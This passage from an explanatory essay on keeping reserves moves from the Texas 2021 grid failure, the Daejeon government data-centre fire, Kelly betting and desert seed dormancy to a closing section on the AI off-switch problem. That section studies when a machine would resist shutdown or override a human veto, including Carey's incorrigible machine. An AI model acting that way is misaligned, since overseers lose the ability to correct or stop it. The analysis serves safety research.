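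MISO applied the rule during the 2021 storm. Its operators identified a transmission line whose loss could endanger the wider grid, and the line failed minutes later. MISO then reduced the power flowing to SPP until the grid was secure again, even though SPP was so short of power that it had to cut off more of its customers.

The reserve rule works well when failures are mostly independent. If a grid has 100 equal units, each with an independent 10% chance of being out of service, the chance that at least 30 are out together is about 1 in 40 million. But if a freeze can disable 30 at once, outages of that size happen as often as such freezes do. ERCOT's required reserve in 2011 could have replaced two large nuclear reactors, whereas the grid lost the equivalent of 34 in 2021.

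Cold also raises demand when supply is falling. FERC and NERC found that ERCOT's forecast of peak demand in an extreme winter was 14.3% too low. ERCOT's planners had based it on past winters, most of them mild, which had too few cold days to show how sharply demand rises when people turn on electric heaters.

### The mandates and the winters since

In June 2021, after the storm, Texas enacted Senate Bill 3, which required power plants to prepare for weather emergencies and introduced inspections. It extended the duty to gas facilities that directly supply power plants and appear on a new state map of the electricity supply chain. By December 2021, generators had to install windbreaks, enclose vulnerable sensors, test their freeze protection monthly in winter and use their best efforts to fix whatever had failed in the storm. The law also required ERCOT to buy reserves for extreme weather,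 and those supplying the reserves in winter had to have fuel on site or another dependable supply.

These rules make protection against cold a constraint, so a company no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by paying for it, but they still depend on enforcement. The Cato Institute reports claims that the rules for gas suppliers contain large loopholes. A national standard that took effect in April 2023 requires generators to have a plan for cold weather, but FERC and NERC noted that it did not require any specific protection. They recommended stricter standards, including retrofitting old plants, and said that owners should have a chance to recover the cost from the market or from customers.

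Texas avoided rolling blackouts in a cold spell around Christmas 2022. *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* (Golding, 2023) found that new rules had fixed many weaknesses but that power plants and gas facilities still failed in the cold. The grid also avoided rolling blackouts in cold spells in January 2024 and February 2025.

None of these was as severe a test as 2021, when Waco stayed at or below freezing for a record 205 hours, according to the National Weather Service. Gruber and colleagues estimate that a freeze as long as that one occurs about once in 141 years. Even if no plant had improved, Texas would have had about an even chance of getting through the five winters after the storm without a severe shortage.

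Texas has also added many large batteries since 2021, which makes it harder to tell how much winterising has helped. Batteries can cover a short peak on a cold morning, but 10,000 megawatts of batteries that last two hours hold only 20,000 megawatt-hours, about 2% of the electricity customers lost in 2021. They could cover more than one peak if the grid had spare power to recharge them in between, but in 2021 ERCOT was short of power for nearly three days.

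## A government data store that had no backup

On 26 September 2025, a fire at the National Information Resources Service (NIRS) in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped 709 government computer systems and destroyed a shared drive that had no backup. A government computer centre earns nothing extra for surviving a fire, whereas a Texas power plant that kept running through the freeze could earn a great deal of money. The centre's protection therefore depends on what officials ask for and what the yearly budget allows.

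NIRS runs data centres that house the computers of many government agencies. *Directions for AI Government Infrastructure, Governance and Innovation* (2026), by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, gives the official account of the fire. It began at about 8.15 pm in a fifth-floor server room, while workers were moving the lithium-ion batteries that kept the computers running through power cuts. The room burned out, and NIRS had shut down every other system by the next morning. Full recovery took 95 days.

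### Why the shared drive had no copy

The lost store, the G-Drive, gave each official up to 30 gigabytes for work files. According to Asia Business Daily's *“We Will Accelerate Recovery”*, it had 125,000 users and held 858 terabytes. The interior ministry believed that final reports had survived, because officials also filed approved documents in another system. But files that existed only on the drive were gone. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work there, with no copies on PCs.

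An interior ministry official explained that the drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and that, unlike other systems, it had no backup. Another ministry source, quoted by BEST Magazine in *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, attributed the missing backup to the drive's capacity alone. The Board of Audit and Inspection, which audits the South Korean government, published its findings on 7 September 2026. Kim Hae-sol (2026), in *Audit Board Calls Data Centre Fire a Wholly Man-Made Disaster*, reports that NIRS had not backed up the drive because its data were large and unstructured, meaning loose files rather than database records. NIRS had not backed up a National Fire Agency data store for the same reason, and those data are also permanently lost.

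The data store's size is a weak excuse for having no backup. Tom's Hardware, in *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*, points out that 858 terabytes is little by data-centre standards. Size matters mostly because storage costs money, so cost is a natural explanation, but none of these officials mentioned it.

By a rough calculation, a copy was probably worth having. Suppose a copy in another city cost $200 per terabyte per year, or about $172,000 a year in total, and the yearly chance of losing the original was 1%. The copy would pay for itself if losing the files did more than $17 million of damage, which is about $137 per user, or perhaps a day's work for each official.

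### What the other systems had

A *backup* is a stored copy of data. A *disaster recovery system* also prepares a way to restart the service at another site. The strongest kind, *active-active*, runs the service at two centres at once, so either can carry on alone. An *active-standby* system keeps a second set of servers ready to take over. The cheapest kind continuously copies the data to another site, but after a failure staff must find servers to run the service.

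Few systems in Daejeon had any of these. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) gives an early count of 647 affected systems, of which 28 had recovery servers and 19 had only the continuous copying. None of the 96 systems destroyed in the fire had recovery servers. The audit later found that 54 of the full 709 systems had disaster recovery, and staff used only seven of those 54 in the recovery.

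Ordinary backups were more common, but 237 of the 709 systems kept the original data and the backup in the same server room. That arrangement protects against a broken disk but not against a fire. It resembles the fail-safe trusses whose spare bars lay almost on top of each other.

### What caused the fire and what made the loss permanent

The fire began during work to move batteries out of the Daejeon centre's server rooms, which was meant to prevent a fire. A former NIRS official told the committee that the centre had a separate basement battery room when it opened in 2005, but that NIRS put batteries in the server rooms after it introduced a government cloud in 2012. NIRS decided to move them back to the basement after a fire at a private data centre in 2022 showed how dangerous this was.

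Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the 3.04 billion won ($2.3 million) contract for this work passed illegally from one company to another. Two firms that were not registered for electrical work dismantled the batteries. They cut the power to only one of eight battery racks and did not insulate the cables properly. The Board presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. NIRS had known outside workers were coming but had not checked whether they were registered.

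A poor first response made the damage worse. NIRS staff did not cut the power to the server room or put up waterproof covers, as their manual required, and they asked firefighters to avoid using water. Firefighters did not start spraying water until three hours after the fire began. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that NIRS had earlier turned away fire inspectors, saying the server rooms were a security zone.

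These failures explain the fire and its spread, but the files were permanently lost because there was no backup. If a copy had been kept in another city, the same fire would have interrupted officials' work without destroying it. A flood or a cyberattack could also have erased the only copy, even if qualified electricians had moved the batteries safely.

### How far this was pruning for cost

Nothing published so far shows that anyone compared the G-Drive with and without a backup and chose the cheaper version. Nobody ran an explicit optimisation, and the motive is inferred from the circumstances. The audit does not support the idea that saving money caused the fire, since NIRS was paying to restore a safeguard when the fire began.

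The evidence that budgeting weakened disaster recovery is mixed. The committee found that agencies had built recovery systems within whatever budget they received, without a common standard, which fits a budget process that trims protection. But when one agency asked in March 2024 for a recovery system for a top-grade service, the obstacle was the lack of a policy on such systems, and NIRS told the agency to wait until there was one.

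Carelessness is a rival explanation. An earlier audit examined a government network failure in 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage* reports that staff had switched off an alert window, so a warning went unnoticed for nearly seven hours. Leaving the window on would have cost nothing, so saving money does not explain why they switched it off.

There is better evidence that NIRS had weak incentives to protect its users. After the fire, it estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won at market value, counting mainly buildings, equipment and clean-up. A study for the Board put the total at 351.1 billion won ($261 million). About 71% of that was indirect, including lost work files, officials' lost working time and the cost to citizens. An organisation that counted only the kinds of losses NIRS counted would see about a sixth of a backup's benefit. An official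 at an agency that used the centre also told the committee that it was hard to claim damages from NIRS, even for failures NIRS had caused.

This is the position of an operator who drops a spare part because customers bear most of the losses. It makes pruning plausible, but it does not show that anyone at NIRS reasoned this way, nor does it make neglect inevitable. The state company Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power built a recovery centre after an earthquake and a typhoon, with a target of restarting within four hours. It tests the centre by cutting power to its headquarters without warning. One of its officials told the committee that such drills interrupt services, so they depend on the determination of the person in charge.

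### A backup centre that never opened in time

Protection can also be lost when its start is repeatedly postponed. Asia Business Daily's *Gongju Center, Intended as Backup for Daejeon* describes a government backup centre in the city of Gongju that was built by May 2023 and due to open in November 2024. After the 2023 network failure, officials decided that the centre should run live duplicates instead of only storing copies, and the opening moved to October 2025. The Daejeon fire happened a few weeks before that date. Even if the centre had been open, it could not have taken over the failed services, because the equipment for live duplicates did not yet exist.

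*Fire at the National Information Resources Service*, published by Bizhankook, quotes a security professor who attributes the delay to a lack of money. A Financial News editorial, *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025), gives the same explanation. The budget figures only partly support this. The Gongju project spent just 77% of its 2024 construction budget of 25.15 billion won, which suggests that the change of plan also delayed it. Its allocation then fell to 1.6 billion won in 2025. The finance ministry cut the request for 2026 from 7.4 billion to 4.3 billion won, but that money was for the year after the fire, so the cut cannot explain the loss.

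Postponing a backup leaves the data without one in the meantime, even though nobody has to decide to go without it. A one-year delay will probably do no harm, and the money can go to something with visible results. But if the risk of a disaster is 2% a year, ten such delays in a row carry about an 18% chance of at least one disaster.

### Ranking systems by their number of users

A government cannot afford a live duplicate of every system, so it has to decide which ones matter most. South Korea had graded its systems mainly by how many agencies and people used them. This proxy works for many services, since more people are inconvenienced when a popular website fails than when an obscure one does, but it underrates a system that a few dispatchers use to send ambulances or track wildfires.

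Han Jeong-ho (2026), in *Public Information Systems Regraded*, reports that some systems that greatly affected people's lives had received low grades because they had few users, and so were restored late after the fire. In August 2026 the interior ministry finished regrading 15,033 systems by their effect on the public. The table combines the new grades with the recovery targets and methods the committee had proposed for each.

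| Grade | Systems | Examples | Target recovery time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 73 | Police emergency line, earthquake warnings, resident registration | Within 1 hour | Active-active |
| A2 | 157 | Urban traffic information | 3 to 12 hours | Active-standby |
| A3 | 671 | Text alerts about missing people | 1 to 5 days | Continuous copying of data |
| A4 | 14,132 | Agencies' home pages | Within 3 weeks | Backups kept at another site |

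The old grades slowed recovery, but so did the lack of target times in NIRS's manual, which led staff to start with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 systems that already had the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore.

The new grades are still a proxy, but they are based on judgements about harm instead of a count of users. Agencies proposed their own grades, and a committee raised some and lowered others that it considered too high. That check matters because a high grade now requires paying for better protection. An agency therefore has a reason to propose too high a grade if it wants money for a recovery system, or too low a grade if it expects to pay from its existing budget.

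### What the government rebuilt and what it put off

The cabinet approved 178.2 billion won in emergency funds for the recovery. Protecting the systems against another disaster costs more. The committee's February 2026 plan set aside 212 billion won for 13 active-active systems and 94 billion won for continuously copying the data of 121 others. Each active-active system costs about 16.3 billion won, 21 times as much as copying the data of one system.

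At those prices, it is not obvious that every important system should have a live duplicate. The two groups together cost 306 billion won, not much less than the estimated damage from the whole fire. Equipment that lasted ten years and prevented all of that damage would pay for itself only if such disasters happened more often than about once every 11 years. This calculation omits running costs, but it also omits deaths, injuries and the smaller failures that the duplicates would cover. The case for a simple copy of the G-Drive is much stronger than the case for duplicating everything.

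By January 2026 NIRS had completed some repairs, including separating the batteries from the servers in Daejeon. The interior ministry then surveyed 1,459 other government computer facilities and found 56 that had not properly separated their lithium batteries. New rules require backups, recovery systems and regular drills.

The recovery systems are late. The February plan was to build the first 134 in 2026. By October, according to Han Jeong-ho's *One Year After the Data Centre Fire* (2026), work on the 13 active-active systems was only about to start and would finish in the first half of 2027. The other 121 were due to have their data copied by then, but would not have servers to run on until 2028. The government also plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. Under the February timetable, more than 7,000 ordinary systems could wait until that year for off-site backups, which the G-Drive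 lacked.

A rule requires the police to protect their information systems, but the budget does not provide for that protection. *20 of 25 Police Information Systems Lack Disaster Recovery* (Kim Ye-ji, 2026) reports figures that the police gave to a member of parliament. In October 2026, 20 of the 25 police systems graded A1 to A3 had no separate recovery system. For three of those 20, which handle traffic information, telephone fraud, and firearms and explosives, the police gave the planned date as "when the budget is secured" or something similar. For the missing-person alerts, they will seek funding only after a three-year replacement of the main system.

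The police system for managing traffic work has the top grade, so it is meant to recover within an hour. The police asked for money to build a recovery system but did not get it. They now plan to replace the main system between 2027 and 2029 and finish its recovery system by December 2030. Until then, a fire could put the main system out of action for several days or more.

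## Desert seeds and gamblers: objectives that keep reserves

Rules and budgets protect the reserves in power grids and data centres. Other reserves survive without such protection, because keeping them raises the score. A gambler who holds back most of the money and a desert plant whose seeds mostly stay in the soil can both outgrow rivals that use everything at once, even though neither objective has a separate term for protecting reserves.

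### How much to bet

Suppose a gambler wins 60% of bets at even money, so each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. A $1 bet returns $1.20 on average, so a gambler who wants the highest average wealth should bet everything every time. Starting with $1, the average after ten such bets is $6.19, but the chance of having any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The whole average comes from the rare gamblers who win all ten bets and end with $1,024.

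Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked instead which stake makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time, every win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and every loss by 1 − f. Over many bets, the share of wins settles near the chance of winning, q, so the growth per bet approaches

(1 + f)^q × (1 − f)^(1−q)

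This is highest when q/(1 + f) = (1 − q)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2q − 1. The rule is now called the *Kelly criterion*. With a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of the gambler's money. Six wins and four losses then multiply the money by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or 1.22, which is about 2% growth per bet.

The table shows the results of 100 bets for gamblers who start with $1.

| Stake per bet | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
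|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 50% | $13,781 | $0.03 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

The two columns depend on different averages. The *arithmetic mean* adds the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For a 20% stake it is 1.04 per bet, and it determines the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers. The *geometric mean* multiplies the results together and takes a root. For the same stake it is 1.02, and it determines how one gambler's money typically grows over many bets. A single result of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other results are.

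Kelly showed that a gambler who bets the best fixed fraction of their money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The forest planner who feared large losses needed a special utility function to justify caution, but Kelly's gambler holds money back only because the size of every later bet depends on what is left.

Without that dependence, the reserve is useless. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His losses then add up instead of multiplying, and he should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected return.

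The rule also requires a good estimate of the odds. If the true chance of winning is 55%, the best stake is 10%, and a gambler who stakes 20% gets almost no growth. Staking 10% is safer. It gives three-quarters of the maximum growth rate if the chance is 60%, and growth of 0.5% per bet if it is 55%. A gambler who is unsure of the odds therefore has a reason to keep a larger reserve than the formula recommends.

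### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but denied that everyone should maximise growth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprinted 1979 essay, Samuelson (2011) concedes that Kelly's gambler will almost certainly beat someone who acts on Samuelson's "own tastes for risk". But people can want things other than finishing ahead most of the time. Kelly had allowed for part of this objection, writing that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

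Suppose a cautious gambler values a final sum w at −1/w, so that halving the money hurts twice as much as doubling it helps. This gambler should stake about 10%. A bolder gambler who values the sum at √w should stake about 38%, even though the typical growth rate at that stake is close to zero.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) explains why these differences do not disappear in a longer game. A long series of bets will almost certainly contain about 60% wins. A series with far more or fewer wins is very unlikely, but it can matter so much to the gambler that it determines the best stake.

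Eden and colleagues prove that, for a standard family of utility functions, the best long-run choice is what Kelly's rule would give for different odds. Only a gambler who values money by its logarithm uses the real odds. The cautious gambler bets as if 55% of bets will win, the bold one as if 69% will, and one who wants the highest average wealth as if every bet will.

Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should let such unlikely events guide them, and suggest that expected-utility theory may be "stretched beyond plausibility" over very long periods. Kelly's rule is therefore right for someone who wants what it maximises, but it doesn't establish that people should want that.

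Samuelson's objection is weaker for plants, because they have no preferences. Natural selection acts only on surviving lineages, so a strategy that nearly always leads to extinction will almost certainly not last, even if its average number of descendants is huge.

### Seeds that wait for another year

An annual plant lives for one season and leaves only seeds. In many desert species, some of those seeds stay *dormant*, alive in the soil without sprouting. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, Cohen (1966) worked out what share of seeds should sprout each year for a population to grow fastest in the long run.

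Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that sprouts yields five new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and every dormant seed survives. If a share g of the seeds sprouts, a good year multiplies the number of seeds by 1 + 4g and a bad year multiplies it by 1 − g. The arithmetic mean of these two multipliers is 1 + 1.5g, which is highest when every seed sprouts. Their geometric mean is the square root of (1 + 4g)(1 − g), which is highest when g is 0.375.

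| Share that sprouts | Multiplication in a good year | Multiplication in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 37.5% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Full germination gives the highest average yearly growth, but the population dies out in the first bad year. A population in which 37.5% of seeds sprout grows by about 25% a year in the long run. Biologists use the term *bet-hedging* for accepting a lower average in return for less variation between generations.

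The gambler and the plant face the same problem. Kelly also derived the share of money to hold back when the racetrack keeps part of every bet. If only one outcome is worth betting on, the best reserve is

(1 − p)/(1 − 1/α)

where p is the probability of that outcome and α is the amount returned for each dollar bet. With p at 0.5 and α at 5, the formula gives 62.5%, exactly the share of seeds that should stay dormant.

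Real seeds can die in the soil, so a plant whose seeds never sprouted would also go extinct (Rees, 1994). Cohen's model includes seed deaths. In the example, if 80% of dormant seeds survive each year, the best share to sprout rises to about 40% and long-run growth falls to 9% a year. If fewer than about 69% survive, the population shrinks whatever share sprouts.

### Testing the prediction in the desert

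Researchers have followed wild annuals at Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, since 1982. They map seedlings after each autumn and winter rain and record how many seeds each plant produces. Since the 1989–90 season, they have also taken soil samples to count the seeds that did not sprout. According to the university's Desert Laboratory, a smaller share of seeds sprout in species whose reproduction varies more with rainfall, as the theory predicts.

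A stronger test is to predict the share for each species, as Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016) did for 12 species in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*. Following earlier work, including a 2014 study by Gremer and Venable, they allowed for competition between seedlings, because models with competition predict germination better. They simulated two slightly different germination strategies competing over 1,500 years, drawn at random from the real record. They kept the strategy with the higher geometric mean and repeated the contest until no alternative could spread.

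The model's best strategy left some seeds dormant in all 12 species. The observed share that sprouted each year ranged from 9% in *Evax multicaulis* to 69% in *Erodium texanum*. The correlation between the predicted and observed shares was 0.65, so the predictions account for a little over 40% of the variation between species. This is good support for a model that was not fitted to the germination data, although 12 species is a small sample.

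Gremer and colleagues note that crowding alone can make it worthwhile for some seeds to wait, so not all dormancy is protection against bad years. The plants also respond to cues about the coming season. In nine species, a strategy that varied from year to year as the real plants did could invade a fixed one. A hypothetical plant with perfect foresight did better still in every species. The real plants have only imperfect information, and better information would reduce their need for a reserve.

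The plants' seeds often stayed dormant at higher rates than the model predicted. Some years may be unsuitable for germination in ways the model did not include, and biological constraints may limit what can evolve. Gremer and colleagues also suggest that thirty years is "just a snapshot" of the history that shaped these species. If worse droughts occurred before the study began, dormancy that looks excessive over those thirty years may be correct over the longer period in which the plants evolved.

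The best share can also change with the climate. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) introduces work by Cuello and colleagues on how shifting rainfall alters the best germination strategy for these plants.

### Why selection keeps the seeds

Seed dormancy persists partly because each year's seeds come from those left after the previous year. A loss in one year therefore reduces every later harvest, just as a lost bet reduces every later stake.

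Dormancy also helps only if the bad years hit most of the lineage together. If each sprouting seed instead had its own independent 50% chance of failure, about half the seeds in a large population would succeed every year. Full germination would then reliably multiply the population by 2.5, and dormancy would only slow its growth. *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories* (Schreiber, 2015) traces this distinction to the biologist John Gillespie. When luck varies mainly between individuals in the same generation, selection for lower variation weakens in proportion to population size.

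The lineage that gives up growth to keep a reserve also benefits from that reserve. In the example, a dormant seed leaves only itself for the next year, while a sprouting seed leaves 2.5 on average, so dormancy puts the individual seed at a disadvantage. But its relatives carry the same genes, and those genes survive the drought in the seeds that waited. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, therefore describe bet-hedging as a strategy of the genotype. By contrast, the Texas generators' customers bore most of the losses from a power cut.

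### When bad years become rare

If bad years become less common, the best reserve gets smaller. In the seed example, it is 1.25 times the probability of a bad year, so 12.5% of seeds should stay dormant if one year in ten is bad, and 1.25% if one in a hundred is. Reducing dormancy to the new best level is an improvement.

Selection can remove the reserve completely before the next bad year. In a good year, a lineage with full germination multiplies by 5 and a cautious one with 37.5% germination by 2.5, so the ratio of cautious seeds to the others halves. If a site can hold 10,000 seeds and begins with equal numbers from each lineage, the expected number of cautious seeds is below one after 14 good years in a row. The next bad year would then probably wipe out the whole population.

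When half of all years are bad, the chance that any given 14 years are all good is about 1 in 16,000. When one year in 20 is bad, the chance is nearly 1 in 2. When bad years are that rare, selection works much as it did on the digital organisms, whose mutation rates fell before a helpful mutation arose.

King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, calculate how often a rare environment must occur for selection to maintain a hedge against it. In their simplified model, selection favours the hedge by a factor of at least R if, approximately,

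sN > ln R and θN > √R

Here N is the population size, s is the hedge's advantage in the rare environment, and θ is how often that environment occurs. For a factor of 100, the rare environment must occur at least once in about 1,000 generations in a population of 10,000, and at least once in about 100 generations in a population of 1,000. A small population can therefore lose a hedge that a large one would keep.

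Selection can cope with much rarer dangers if they strike individuals separately. *Risk management in biological evolution* (Wagner, 2003) compares two types of organism, with 100,000 of each. Each year, a hazard kills 1 in 1,000 of one type and 1 in 10,000 of the other, on average. A single family line could go more than 1,000 years without such a death, but the better-protected type loses about 90 fewer members every year. Protection spreads if it prevents more deaths than the number of births lost to it. A large population provides many separate trials each year, whereas a drought that hits every plant together provides only one.

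Even frequent disasters may not preserve a hedge if they tend to repeat. Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, simulated microbes of two forms, A and B. Each round had a 10% chance of a disaster that killed every microbe of one form. Lineages differed in how often their offspring switched form. When lineages lived alone, those with a switching rate of 10% almost always survived for 100,000 rounds, while those with rates of 2.5% or less always died out.

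The result changed when fast and slow switchers shared a limited space and successive disasters usually hit the same form. Fast switchers kept producing the vulnerable form and losing it, so slow switchers replaced them. The population was then more likely to die out when a disaster hit the other form. Libby and Ratcliff found that dividing the microbes among several sites, with some migration between them, reduced this risk.

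Gardeners can remove bad years by watering and weeding. If they collect seed only from the plants that grew that season, seeds that stayed dormant contribute nothing to the collection. Ensslin, Van de Vyver and colleagues (2017), in *Ex situ cultivation entails high risk of seed dormancy loss*, compared seeds of 72 species from the beds of a Belgian botanic garden with seeds from the wild. Overall, the garden seeds germinated more and had less dormancy. Short-lived species were especially affected, while perennials, which do not depend on a single season, showed no detectable difference.

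Selection may not explain the whole difference, since a mother plant's growing conditions can also affect its seeds. *A Comparative Analysis of Dormancy and Germination of Arable Herb Seeds* (2026) cites research that found changes in one species after a single generation of cultivation, which leaves little time for selection.

Cultivation may weaken plants in ways that show only when conditions get harder. *Eight generations of native seed cultivation reduces plant fitness* compares farmed and wild plants of *Clarkia pulchella*, a North American wildflower. Several traits of the farmed plants had changed in ways that lowered their fitness, especially under environmental stress.

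To keep dormancy in cultivated plants, Ensslin and colleagues recommend treating seeds so that the dormant ones sprout too, and planting out seedlings at different times. This takes extra work, but it lets slow seeds contribute to the next generation even though the garden has no droughts.

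## A machine deciding whether to keep its off switch

A dormant seed helps the lineage that keeps it, but a machine's off switch mainly helps the people around the machine, so it is less clear that an optimiser would keep the switch. The switch is a form of redundancy because a person's judgement can take over if the machine's objective is wrong, as a spare bar in a truss takes the load when another breaks.

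A machine cannot achieve most goals once someone has switched it off, so it seems to have a reason to prevent shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) quotes Elliott Thornley, who gives a leading statement of the problem. The task is to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out the easy answer of a machine that does nothing.

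### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering one action. Its objective is to benefit a particular person, but it does not know how much the action is worth to that person. It has three choices:

- act at once, which gives the person no chance to block the action
- stop, which is worth zero
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it or switches the robot off, which is also worth zero.

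Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. A well-informed person would block the action only when it is harmful, so proposing it first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The check is therefore worth 2, which is the expected loss it prevents.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and proposing both yield 10, so the check adds no value. Suppose delay and attention reduce the yield of proposing by 1. The uncertain robot should still propose the action, because proposing yields 8 and acting yields 7, but the certain robot should just act, because proposing would lower its yield from 10 to 9.

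The table varies the probability of harm, with no cost for asking. The last column compares proposing with acting or stopping, whichever is better.

| Probability that the action is harmful | Act at once | Propose and wait | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | −18.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

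Asking is most useful when acting and stopping look equally good. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is between 5% and 90%. Below 5% the robot does better by acting without asking, and above 90% by stopping without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If U is the action's value and the person always makes the right choice, the check is worth

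min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is the expected benefit the robot would give up by stopping (9 in the example), and the second is the expected harm it would risk by acting (2 in the example). The result is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

The proof assumes that the robot's objective is the person's benefit and that its probabilities are sound. It also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly. Finally, it assumes that asking the person carries no penalty, that the game is played only once, and that the robot has no other way to learn the action's value.

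The person's decision also has to carry information. If the switch turned the robot off at random 10% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, less than the 7 from acting at once. A robot that treated button presses as random would have no reason to keep the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to ask but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

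### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the child cannot judge whether the car is driving badly.

Suppose the person in the worked example gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or harmful. Proposing is then worth

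0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1 × ε × 20 = 9 − 11ε

This is less than 7 if the person is wrong more than about 18% of the time. If asking reduces the value by 1, the limit falls to about 9%.

The more confident a machine is, the lower the human error rate at which acting without asking becomes the better choice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that may book a hotel for someone. The assistant treats all values of the booking from −10 to 90 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the person never errs. If the person errs about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking becomes the better choice. Neth adds that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, if the assistant is confident enough.

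Most people are less likely to err when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by letting the person allow an action of value U with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means worse judgement. At β = 5, the person in the worked example blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the harmful one 2% of the time. Proposing is then worth 7.9, so the robot should still ask. At β = 10, the error rates are 27% and 12% and proposing is worth 6.3, so it should not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

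Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. Suppose the person in the worked example is wrong 20% of the time. After a refusal, the action still has a 69% chance of being good and an expected value of about 0.8, so a robot that could hear the answer and then decide for itself would act anyway. Listening to free information does the robot no harm, but the person no longer has an effective veto.

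One reply is that a machine should sometimes overrule a mistaken person, as the car should overrule the toddler. Neth accepts this when the machine's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to avoid having to specify people's values correctly in advance, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those values is presumably just as hard.

Neth argues more generally that proving machines will always defer requires strong assumptions, which real machines may not satisfy, while weaker assumptions prove little. For example, the standard argument that information is always worth having requires the machine to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could probably only approximate it.

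### A machine that is confident in the wrong objective

How much the robot values the check depends on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose the true probability of harm is 10% but the robot estimates 1%. It then values the check at 0.2 and will not give up 1 to keep it, although the check is worth 2 at the true probability. A machine with a wrong model may therefore judge oversight useless when it is most useful.

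*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how harmful this can be. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which a machine learns what a person values by interacting with them. In Carey's example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine calculates the −50 as +54.

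A machine with the error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both of the action's possible values look better than 1. In 5% of cases this loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the machine does more harm than good on average. A shutdown instruction that the machine may choose to follow makes no difference, because the faulty machine calculates that it should carry on.

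Carey then considers a machine built to stop on command, whatever it calculates. The person orders the safe action and shuts the machine down if it disobeys. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The built-in stop is a constraint, like the fail-safe rule for trusses, so it does not matter how much value the machine assigns to stopping. The protection lasts only while the stop remains available, and Carey finds that simply rewarding the machine for shutting down does not keep it available. A large enough reward also makes a working machine shut down.

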